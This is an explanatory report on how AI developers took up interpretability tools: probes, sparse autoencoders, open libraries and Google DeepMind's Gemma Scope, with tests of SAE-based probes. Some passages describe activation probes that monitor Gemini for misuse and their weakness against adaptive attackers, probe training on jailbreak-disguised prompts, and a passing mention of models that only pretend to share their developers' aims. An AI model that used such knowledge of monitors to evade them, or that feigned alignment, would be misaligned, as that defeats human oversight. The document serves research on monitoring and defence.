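# How AI developers took up interpretability tools

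## What was on offer, and what counts as uptake

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. It is needed because engineers design the training process that produces a network's abilities, but nobody writes down how the finished model reaches an answer, and in most cases nobody knows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and more than a dozen other organisations, lists several things this understanding could let people do, including monitoring systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, correcting them from the inside, and predicting what they will do in untested situations. It describes the field as still a long way from most of these goals.

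Since about 2022, researchers have freely released much of what interpretability work requires, including software, trained components and published methods. Some companies that build language models have adopted parts of it. Readers need three technical ideas to understand what those companies adopted.

### Activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, every layer adds to each token's vector. One part of the layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part processes the information already in the vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

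*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations are lists of 512 and 1,024 numbers. There is little reason to expect any one of those numbers to mean something by itself. Information about whether a prompt asks for malware, for example, may well be recoverable from the list, but it is spread across many entries. Probes and sparse autoencoders are two ways to extract it. Both require access to the activations, which a developer has for its own models and outsiders have only for models whose weights are public.

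### The linear probe

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (3, 4), and the probe has weights w = (1, −0.25) and constant b = −1. The sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. If the probe detects harmful requests and its operator has set the threshold at 0.5, it flags this request. To find w and b, a researcher collects texts labeled harmful or harmless, runs them through the language model, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b, without changing the model, until the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

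The linear probe started out as a diagnostic. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached probes to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. Their probes chose among many classes, so they used the softmax function, of which the sigmoid is the two-class case. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block of layers. It dropped at nearly every step, though the network had not been explicitly trained to make the answer easy to read from its middle layers. In another experiment, they built a deliberately unwieldy network of 128 layers, with a shortcut around the first half. The network trained and its loss looked fine, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half.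 Language researchers had arrived at much the same idea a year earlier, in work by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

An accurate probe shows that the activation correlates with the label, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that the model may not use that information. This is a serious gap for a scientist trying to explain a model's behaviour, though it may not matter much to someone who wants an alarm. Sharkey and colleagues allow that a correlation can be acceptable as long as it holds up on the data the probe is later used on, but that condition is hard to meet.

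Turning a probe's reading into an alarm takes very little new mathematics. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic version that averages w · x over all the tokens of a prompt, applies the sigmoid and compares the result with a threshold. Google's better-performing probes, such as attention probes, weight the tokens unequally. Probes are attractive because they cost little to run. Having a second language model read all the traffic could double the cost of serving it, whereas a probe adds only a small calculation to activations the monitored model has already computed.

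### The sparse autoencoder

A probe can only find what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. The idea behind it is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents many more concepts than its activations have numbers, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of possible activations and using only a few of them at a time. If so, one should be able to rewrite any activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. An SAE is a small network that learns the list. It has an encoder, which turns the activation x into a set of coefficients f, one per direction, and a decoder, which adds the directions back up into an approximation x̂:

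f = ReLU(E x + e)

x̂ = D f + d

E and D are matrices of learned weights, e and d are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The columns of D are the directions, usually called features. OpenAI's papers call them latents, as do Google DeepMind's on Gemma Scope. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases when the approximation uses more features or larger coefficients. λ sets the weight of this penalty.

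Take x = (3, 4) again and an SAE with three features, one more than the number of entries in the activation: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The rows of E are these same directions, with constants e = (−3.5, −4.5, −0.1) and d = 0. Before the ReLU, the encoder produces −0.5, −0.5 and 4.9. The ReLU sets the two negatives to zero, so f = (0, 0, 4.9), and the decoder returns 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92). The reconstruction error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.98 and the loss is 0.99. The first two features could rebuild the activation perfectly, with coefficients 3 and 4, but the penalty would then be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. Training therefore leads to the solution with a single active feature and a slight error. The coefficient is 4.9 rather than 5 because the penalty also shrinks the coefficients of features that should be active. Later designs, such as the JumpReLU SAEs of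 Gemma Scope, are meant to avoid this by penalising the number of active features instead of their size.

To find out what the third feature means, somebody has to look at the texts that activate it. Cunningham and colleagues automated this by having GPT-4 write a description of each feature. They then measured how well predictions based on the description matched the feature's real activity on other text, with 1 as a perfect correlation. Among the first five features in one layer of the model, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms and court references 0.19, and a vague description about actions −0.11. On average the features scored higher than the alternatives they tried, though the advantage had almost disappeared by the final layer. People can interpret many SAE features, but not all of them.

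SAE reconstructions also lose some of the information in the real activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced the real activations with SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model. The model's performance fell by 10% when the SAE had trained on text from the task at hand, and by 40% when it had trained on the full range of text. The transcoder, a related tool that predicts a layer's output from its input, shares many of the SAE's problems.

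### Four things that can move

A developer that "adopts interpretability" may be taking code, artifacts, methods or people from a research group, and these transfer in very different ways.

Code is the most portable in principle, because a library that reads activations from one transformer can usually read them from another after some adaptation. Kramár, for instance, wrote a Python library called Mishax to adapt Google DeepMind's interpretability code to new models in its open-weight Gemma family, and the company then published the library.

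An artifact is a trained object, such as the weights of an SAE, and is specific to the model it was trained on. An SAE for Pythia-70M expects 512 numbers, so it cannot accept an activation from Pythia-410M, which has a different length. Matching lengths would not help much, because separately trained models need not represent the same concept in the same direction. According to Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, probes and SAEs usually have to be rebuilt for each new language model.

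An SAE can still work on a close relative of the model it was trained on. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) took SAEs trained on a base model, which has only had its first training on raw text, and tested them on the version tuned to follow instructions. Splicing them in harmed the tuned model's predictions hardly more than splicing in SAEs trained on that version, although they compared less well on a direct measure of reconstruction. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same for a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens, at every layer tested except the deepest. An SAE can also remain useful after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), the share of variance that a released SAE failed to capture in Gemma 3 1B rose from 1.1% to 2.4% after a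 pruning method called Wanda removed half the weights. A cruder method, which deletes the smallest weights, raised it to 7.7%.

Kim and colleagues go further by trying to connect unrelated models. They learn a shared space, with a pair of linear adapters that map each model into and out of it. Probes trained in that space on four small open models scored an average of 0.966 across nine behaviours, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.959 on a fifth model, OLMo, which was not used to train them. But all five models had first passed a compatibility screen on which the rejected candidates scored 5% or less, and the largest has 7 billion parameters. The preprint also dates from August 2026, so it cannot explain what developers did before then. In the period that matters here, a company with its own closed model could not download an SAE for it. It could either train its own or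 use somebody else's SAE on somebody else's open model.

A method is a published recipe, and probes are easier than SAEs to reuse in this form. A probe's trained weights are as tied to one model as an SAE's are, so strictly speaking they too are an artifact, but they take much less work to remake. A developer can run the same labelled texts through the new model and fit a few hundred or a few thousand weights. Lieberum and colleagues give this contrast as a reason for releasing Gemma Scope, since SAEs, unlike probes, "can be highly expensive and difficult to train". They report that storing the activations of 8 billion tokens from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes of disk. A released SAE therefore saves its user much more work than a released probe does, though it fits very few models, while the recipe for a probe can be used on any model.

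People can also carry experience with interpretability tools from one project to another, which is easy to overlook because it does not show up in a software repository. Bilal Chughtai is listed under Apollo Research, a safety organisation, on the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, and under Google DeepMind on the 2026 paper about probes for Gemini. Four of that paper's seven authors had worked on Gemma Scope. Someone who has spent two years on SAEs has a feel for which results to trust, and can apply it to a project that uses no SAEs. Any such influence is real but nearly impossible to measure from outside.

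### Three levels of uptake, and how anyone would know

Uptake can mean research, audit or production use. In research use, a developer's staff apply a tool in papers. In audit use, they apply it to a particular model before or around its release, and the findings may affect what happens next. In production use, the tool runs on real traffic as part of the system that serves the public. The distinction matters because a technique can be common in the literature without being used in any product.

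Evidence of uptake is weaker for higher-stakes uses. For research use, there are papers, which name the models and tools involved and which others can often check. There are also download counts, but these do not show who downloaded a file or whether they used it. For audits, the main source is the system card, a document in which the developer reports a model's tests and safeguards and chooses what to include. For production, there is often little evidence beyond the company's own statements. Kramár and colleagues state that their findings "informed" the probes that Google has deployed against misuse in versions of Gemini open to the public. Their statement deserves weight because they were in a position to know. Still, an outsider cannot inspect the deployed system, and "informed" could describe a probe copied line by line from the paper or one that only borrows its lessons.

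Nearly all the evidence above the research level comes from developers reporting on themselves. They have more reason to mention safety work that succeeded than to describe a tool they tried and dropped. It is even harder to tell whether a developer that has published nothing about probes uses any, because a company that runs a probe on live traffic has good reason not to describe it. Attackers could use the description, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

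Did ready-made components make interpretability easier to adopt than its results alone would have? A developer might have tried the tools because the code and trained SAEs were already available and a first experiment took little effort. Or it might have wanted whatever did the job best for the money, and would have built the tools from scratch if necessary. Sharkey and colleagues hold the field to this second standard, arguing that interpretability methods must prove competitive with the alternatives on engineering goals. Both histories end with a developer using interpretability, so distinguishing them requires details, above all whether the developer reused what others had released or rebuilt it, and what else it could have used.

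## Open libraries: TransformerLens, SAELens, nnsight, Neuronpedia and circuit-tracer

Software is the easiest to reuse of all the things interpretability researchers have released, but there is little public evidence that developers run the open libraries on their main commercial models. At Anthropic, the in-house tool came before the open one. The libraries reached developers mostly through work on small open models, shared conventions, and people who had used them before joining.

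### What a library does

Ordinary software for running a language model discards the activations after computing a prediction. An interpretability library lets a researcher read or change them. The researcher loads a model and attaches hooks, small functions that run when the computation reaches a chosen point, such as the output of layer 5. A hook receives the activation at that point and can save a copy, which researchers call caching, or return a different vector for the model to use instead.

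These operations are enough for activation patching, a standard way to find out where a model holds a piece of information. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". Let s be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", and suppose that s is 4 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. The researcher runs the first prompt and caches its activations. Then they rerun the second prompt with a hook at layer 5 that swaps in the Eiffel Tower activation at the last token of the landmark's name. If s is now 2.6, the swap has restored this share of the difference:

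(2.6 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 5.6 / 7 = 0.8

Swapping in one vector from one layer shifted the model's answer most of the way from "Rome" to "Paris". Patching shows that the answer depends on the vector at that layer and token, which a probe can't show. A researcher can repeat the swap at every layer and token to map how the information reaches the end of the prompt.

PyTorch, the framework in which most open models run, already has hooks for reading and changing a model's internal values, so nobody strictly needs a library to do this. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) wrote the same experiment with PyTorch's hooks and with their own library, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The experiment sets three numbers inside layer 16 to 10, after which the model completes "The truth is the" with "lie". The intervention takes six lines with hooks and three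 with the library. The saving is modest and matters mainly to someone who runs many experiments on many models, each of which names its parts differently.

### What each library added

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. In the library's README, he recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling" when he left. Plenty of software existed for training and running models, but very little for examining their internals. He based the library's core features on Garcon, a tool he knew from Anthropic.

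According to an early tutorial, *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, TransformerLens supported more than 40 models. By 2026 its README put the number at over 9,000, in more than 50 architecture families. With so many models per family, a great many must be close variants that run on the same code, so the increase is less dramatic than it looks. The library used to load a model's weights into its own implementation of the transformer and rearrange them by default. Version 3 keeps the weights as supplied by Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models.

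*SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) provides code for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and lets users load SAEs trained by others with a single call. Joseph Bloom had helped create the demand for such a tool with *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), which came with both weights and training code. (The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds.) TransformerLens had its own SAE code for a while, but its maintainers removed it in version 2.0 and moved the functionality to SAELens.

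The nnsight library, from a group centred on Northeastern University, lets researchers experiment on models too large for their own hardware. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory to run, far more than most academics have. The library records the steps of an experiment as a graph before merging them with the model's computation. Because the graph is a separate object, the researcher can send it to another machine by adding "remote=True" to the code. That machine is usually part of the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded American cluster that keeps large open models loaded and lets many users share each copy. In June 2026 its models included Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The computing time is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users need an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States.

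Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues justified the project with a survey of 184 interpretability papers. For the largest open model in each paper, they looked up the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open models had come out in that time. The team suspects that engineering obstacles are part of the reason. A developer who read this literature in 2024 would have found mostly results on models far weaker than its own.

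Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin launched in 2023, lets people browse SAE features without writing code. Each feature has a page with the texts that activate it most strongly, the output tokens it makes more or less likely, and usually a description written by a language model. Developers have also used the site to present their work. Lieberum and colleagues put the public demonstration of Gemma Scope there, and Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* covers an SAE that OpenAI trained in 2023. More recently, Neuronpedia's staff worked with OpenAI on a viewer for an experimental model that writes Python. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe the viewer in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* and warn that nobody has fully validated it yet.

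### circuit-tracer, a method that came from a developer

The fifth library, circuit-tracer, is an open version of a method developed at Anthropic. In March 2025 *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, described how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features led a model to a particular next token and how much each feature contributed to later ones. Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public, so outsiders could not reproduce the results. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, then wrote circuit-tracer with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library that May, together with an interface on Neuronpedia.

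The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) runs a prompt through the model and uses transcoders to break each layer's processing into features. It then fixes the attention patterns, which decide how information moves between tokens, at the values they had on this prompt. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features and from the prompt's tokens, so the library can calculate every contribution exactly. It puts whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce into separate "error" nodes, then prunes the weak connections. The user labels the remaining features, groups those that seem to do the same job, and tests the resulting explanation by changing the features.

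The library's best-known demonstration repeats one from Anthropic's study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the graph contained a group of features for Texas between Dallas and Austin, as it had in Anthropic's study. A similar prompt about Oakland gave a group for California. Hanna and colleagues then returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 0.303.

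This is good evidence that the features can control the answer, but weaker evidence about what the model ordinarily does, because activations of minus four times and ten times the usual size are well outside the normal range. The graphs also don't show why the model attended to one token and not another, since the method holds attention fixed. When much of a graph's flow comes from error nodes, the graph may miss important mechanisms.

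Open and closed tools had become closely linked by the time Hanna and Piotrowski built circuit-tracer. The library runs on TransformerLens by default, with nnsight as an experimental alternative, and for Gemma 2 2B it can use transcoders from Gemma Scope. TransformerLens grew out of an idea for an interface that Nanda brought with him from Anthropic, and Anthropic's fellows later used it as the base for releasing a newer Anthropic method. Staff at another developer have since built on circuit-tracer. Lin and colleagues report that Hanna and Zheng Zhao extended it to accept transcoders trained by a team at Meta.

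### What the usage figures show

Public figures on these libraries are patchy. In June 2026, NDIF claimed on its home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, more than 110 published papers, at least 850 stars for nnsight on the code-sharing site GitHub and 1,200 members in its chat community. By August, Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* listed 951 stars and 91 forks (copies people make to modify the code). For comparison, OpenAI's repository for its GPT-2 SAEs had 445 stars in March 2025.

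Starring a repository only bookmarks it, so the number of papers is better evidence of use, although that number comes from the project itself and covers both nnsight and NDIF. None of these figures separates employees of AI companies from students. A company could also depend heavily on a library and barely affect the totals, since one download onto its internal systems can serve hundreds of staff. The figures show that nnsight has a research community of some size, but evidence about developers has to come from their code and papers.

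### Shared names and shared people

OpenAI's code is the clearest case of a leading developer using an open library directly. The instructions in OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* (2024) load GPT-2 with TransformerLens, cache its activations and pass them to an SAE. GPT-2 is a small model that OpenAI had released years before, and the example does not show how OpenAI reads activations from the models it sells.

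OpenAI's example shows how far TransformerLens's conventions had spread. TransformerLens gives each point in a transformer a standard name, such as "blocks.6.hook_resid_post" for the vector leaving layer 6. OpenAI had its own names, and its example includes a short table that translates them into TransformerLens names. The SAEs in the example are also available on Hugging Face as *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs*, reformatted for SAELens and organized by TransformerLens name.

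Google DeepMind's researchers have also used TransformerLens conventions to explain their work. In a 2024 progress update by the company's interpretability team, Conmy and Nanda steered GPT-2 XL towards angry text by adding an SAE feature for anger to its activations. They trained their own SAEs, citing the success of Bloom's on GPT-2 small as an inspiration, and wrote their pseudocode in the library's style.

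Nanda's presence there suggests that developers also came to these tools through people who had worked with them. He is named on the 2021 description of Garcon at Anthropic, then created TransformerLens, and by 2024 was on the Gemma Scope team at Google DeepMind. Several other researchers in the README's gallery of work done with TransformerLens later contributed to developers' research. Arthur Conmy and Tom Lieberum each co-wrote a 2023 paper in the gallery, and both worked on Gemma Scope. Wes Gurnee, the first author of another, was a core contributor to Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* two years later.

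Callum McDougall is also listed as an Anthropic author on that 2025 paper. He had already written a tool for visualising SAE features and the interpretability tutorials for ARENA, a training course in AI safety research whose exercises use TransformerLens. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the 2023 SAE study on the Pythia models, is listed too. Hanna and Piotrowski were connected to Anthropic through a programme the company ran.

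These bylines show that people with experience of the open tools went on to do interpretability at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not that either company hired anyone for that experience. Researchers good enough to be hired would probably have used whatever tools existed, and in 2023 TransformerLens was an obvious choice for anyone outside a large company. Still, the libraries let researchers build up a record of published work without access to a developer's models, and some of them probably could not have done so otherwise.

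### Why developers built their own

Anthropic had no open library to use when it built its internal tool. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021) described the tool before TransformerLens existed. At that time, researchers usually studied small models in a notebook, using PyTorch's hooks. Anthropic wanted to do the same with its largest models, but they were too big for one GPU and sometimes for one computer, and there was no obvious way to adapt the notebook method to them.

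Garcon solves this by running the model on a server, with one process for each GPU. The researcher connects from a notebook and sends hook functions to the server, which applies them on whichever machine holds the relevant part of the model and returns only what the researcher requested. This greatly reduces traffic when, for instance, a researcher wants the ten texts that most strongly activate each neuron. A hook can keep a running list on the server while the model processes millions of examples, instead of returning every activation. Elhage and colleagues reported using Garcon for "essentially all" of their interpretability work and said that other teams at Anthropic used it too. They offered to discuss the design with other labs but did not release the code, which they described as closely tied to Anthropic's models and infrastructure.

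Google DeepMind's situation was different, because by 2024 the open libraries existed and its researchers knew them well. But the team works in JAX, Google's own framework, while TransformerLens and nnsight are for PyTorch. János Kramár explained the consequences in the same progress update that includes Conmy and Nanda's experiment. Interpretability researchers need access to nearly every step of a model's code, and the engineers who maintain that code may not want it full of hooks. A researcher can make a separate copy, but it goes out of date as the original changes.

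Kramár also describes a problem specific to JAX, which compiles a program before running it. Compilation is much quicker if a model's identical layers share one loop. But with the usual tools, reading a single layer inside such a loop can require storing every layer's activations, and the hardware may run out of memory.

In Mishax, which Google DeepMind released alongside Gemma Scope in July 2024, Kramár addressed the maintenance problem by leaving the model's original files unchanged. When the program starts, Mishax finds chosen lines in the model's code and replaces them with versions that expose the activations. A second component presents the model's run as a simple loop, in which the researcher can inspect each activation and replace it before the model continues. Kramár found this more convenient than the hook functions of TransformerLens and Garcon. Lieberum and colleagues credit Mishax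 with enabling much of the work behind Gemma Scope, but few outsiders seem to have wanted it. More than a year after its release, Google DeepMind's *Mishax* had 134 stars and 8 forks on GitHub. Google DeepMind's *Penzai* (2024), also hosted on the company's GitHub account, is a separate JAX toolkit for examining and altering trained models.

Other obstacles can be inferred. A library built for published architectures needs extra work to support a secret one. Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer is designed for models that fit on a single GPU, and the largest they tested had 14 billion parameters. A company unwilling to hand over its weights cannot use a shared service such as NDIF, though it may still be able to run nnsight in-house. Some of these gaps are narrowing. In February 2025, NDIF (2025) announced that nnsight could work with vLLM, an open-source engine for serving models at scale.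 The reasons Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given in writing are about engineering. Anthropic cited model size, and Google DeepMind cited JAX and the difficulty of keeping hooks in a codebase that other people maintain.

AI developers could also rebuild such tools with little work. Anthropic wrote Garcon in about 1,000 lines of code on top of its existing systems for running large models. Independent researchers in 2022 had no such systems, and Nanda wrote TransformerLens for them. A free library saved an AI developer perhaps a few weeks of an engineer's time, and most of the remaining work was connecting it to private model code, which no outsider could do in advance.

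## Gemma Scope, its tests and its successor

An AI developer can rewrite an interpretability library in a few weeks, but a full set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for a modern language model takes far more resources to produce. Google DeepMind trained such a set for its open Gemma 2 models and released it for free in July 2024 as Gemma Scope. Researchers could then test whether SAEs had practical uses without training their own. For detecting a known property in a model's activations, a plain linear probe nearly always did as well as SAEs or better. Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research in 2025, but at the end of that year it released a second, much larger suite. Google's published accounts of the two suites describe research, but no audit of a commercial model or use in a product.

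### What it took to build

By mid-2024 several groups had trained SAEs, mostly on very small models or on a single layer of a larger one. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with bigger models, but outsiders could not get the weights. Following a computation from layer to layer required SAEs throughout a model, and Lieberum and colleagues thought the cost of training them was holding back research outside industry.

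Much of the difficulty was in handling data. Each token of text produces a new activation at every point studied in the model. Saving the activations for 8 billion tokens at all the chosen points in Gemma 2 2B and 9B takes about 17 pebibytes of disk. The team stored them because it calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost at least ten times less than running the language model again to regenerate them. The disks also had to be fast. An SAE is much smaller than a language model, so each training step is short, and training just one on Gemma 2 9B at full speed meant reading more than a gibibyte per second. The team built a system of shared servers so that several SAEs could train from one stream of data.

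Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes of activations in total. By their comparisons, they used over 20% as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and about 15% as much as Google used to train Gemma 2 9B. Few university groups could have afforded the storage or the computing.

Gemma Scope covers three sites in each layer: the output of attention, the output of the MLP (which processes what is already in the vector), and the vector that leaves the layer. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42. That makes 204 sites, and the team trained SAEs of two sizes at each, for a total of 408. It also trained wider SAEs at selected layers, some with about a million features, and a few SAEs for the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million features, although many of the features probably overlap. The total is over 2,000 SAEs if versions with different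 levels of sparsity are counted separately.

### JumpReLU

These SAEs differ from the basic design in how they treat weak signals. Suppose the encoder of a basic SAE gives a feature a reading of 3 on text that has nothing to do with it. Training can silence that reading by adding a constant of −3.5, but the constant applies everywhere, so a genuine reading of 10 comes out as 6.5. JumpReLU instead compares each feature's reading z with a threshold θ, which the SAE learns in training:

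JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With θ = 3.5, the reading of 3 becomes 0 and the reading of 10 stays at 10. The penalty in the loss is now λ times the number of active features:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

In the earlier example, the activation x is (3, 4) and the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Without any constants, the encoder produces 3, 4 and 5. Thresholds of 3.5, 4.5 and 1 turn these into 0, 0 and 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which equals x. With λ = 0.2 the loss is 0.2, whereas using the first two features would give a loss of 0.4. The basic SAE's coefficient was 4.9 rather than 5.

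The design makes the thresholds harder to train. Training normally adjusts a parameter by following the slope of the loss, but moving a threshold very slightly usually leaves the number of active features unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. The team used a smoothed estimate of the slope instead.

JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations slightly better than rival designs at the same sparsity, and human raters found their features about as easy to interpret as those of the rivals. Neither result shows that the features are useful. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality, and they listed problems for others to work on with the new weights. These included comparing SAEs with fair baselines at detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) and finding out whether SAEs identify a model's own concepts.

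### A test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with baselines by testing whether probes work better when trained on SAE features instead of raw activations. The two lead researchers were at MIT, and two of their three co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped build Gemma Scope. There was some reason to expect an improvement, because if features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should have less opportunity to fit accidental patterns in a small or messy dataset.

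They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and passed the last token's activation at layer 20 to a Gemma Scope SAE. They then picked the 16 or 128 features, out of the SAE's thousands, whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a linear probe on those. They compared this probe with five standard classifiers that used the raw activation, including an ordinary linear probe, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network.

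The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. To judge what SAEs added, the team imagined a practitioner who tries every method, keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and applies it to new test data. Adding a method can lower this practitioner's test score. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and 0.87 on the test, while a linear probe scores 0.90 and 0.89. The practitioner picks the SAE probe and scores 0.02 lower on the test than the linear probe would have.

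With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, so they also tested with as few as 2 training examples, with one answer as rare as 5%, and with up to half of the training labels flipped. For eight datasets they also changed the test texts, for instance by translating them. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions, and often did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the altered texts. The main results also held on Llama 3.1 8B, for which another group had released SAEs.

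One of the translated datasets shows how an SAE probe can fail. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English text, with an AUC of 0.99. On French text its AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature represented the English expression rather than the idea of a living room and did not respond to the French phrase at all. Lieberum and colleagues had already found that Gemma Scope reconstructed activations least well on a multilingual collection of European parliamentary debates, and suspected that this was because the training text was mostly English.

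The results also depended heavily on the strength of the baselines. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of comparisons their SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline probes still read only the last token. Once the team added an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team writes that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline, although they had wanted SAEs to win.

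Probing is only one possible use of SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might give a probe only a small advantage. Newer SAE designs might do better, but across eight of them, the improvement over time was too small to distinguish from chance. Still, the study is much broader than the earlier one with a favourable result, partly because Gemma Scope made SAEs easier to test. The researchers could download ready-made SAEs with 16,000, 131,000 and a million features and spend their effort on datasets and baselines.

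### Google DeepMind tests its own tool

In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. A year later Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all but one of whom had worked on Gemma Scope, reported on a project to find out whether this work was proving useful. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, such as recognising a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, they should already make something new possible.

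The team trained probes to recognise when a user intends harm, a task that matters to any company with a chatbot. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the team disguised some harmful requests with four jailbreaks and put alarming text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The important test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two jailbreaks and two kinds of innocent task that were not in the training data. A detector in real use would also face unfamiliar disguises, because attackers keep inventing new ones.

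An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature separated even the training prompts properly. A probe on about 20 SAE features worked well on the training data and similar prompts, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted that the ordinary probe would do worse than the SAE probe on unfamiliar prompts.

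The team checked whether the SAEs were simply a poor match for chat. Gemma Scope's few SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary documents formatted as conversations, so the team trained them further on the model's real replies. This closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Its AUC was 0.002 lower than that of a linear probe trained on the activations themselves on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the further-trained SAEs. Since both probes were of the same kind, the SAE must have discarded information that mattered little for familiar prompts but more for unfamiliar ones.

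Because a score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement, the task could only show whether SAEs came close to it. Smith and colleagues were also unsure why the SAEs had failed. "Harmful intent" may not reduce to a handful of simpler concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE would struggle. Or the model may have such concepts, but the SAE misses or distorts them. Better training might fix the second problem, but the first would be a problem for the whole approach.

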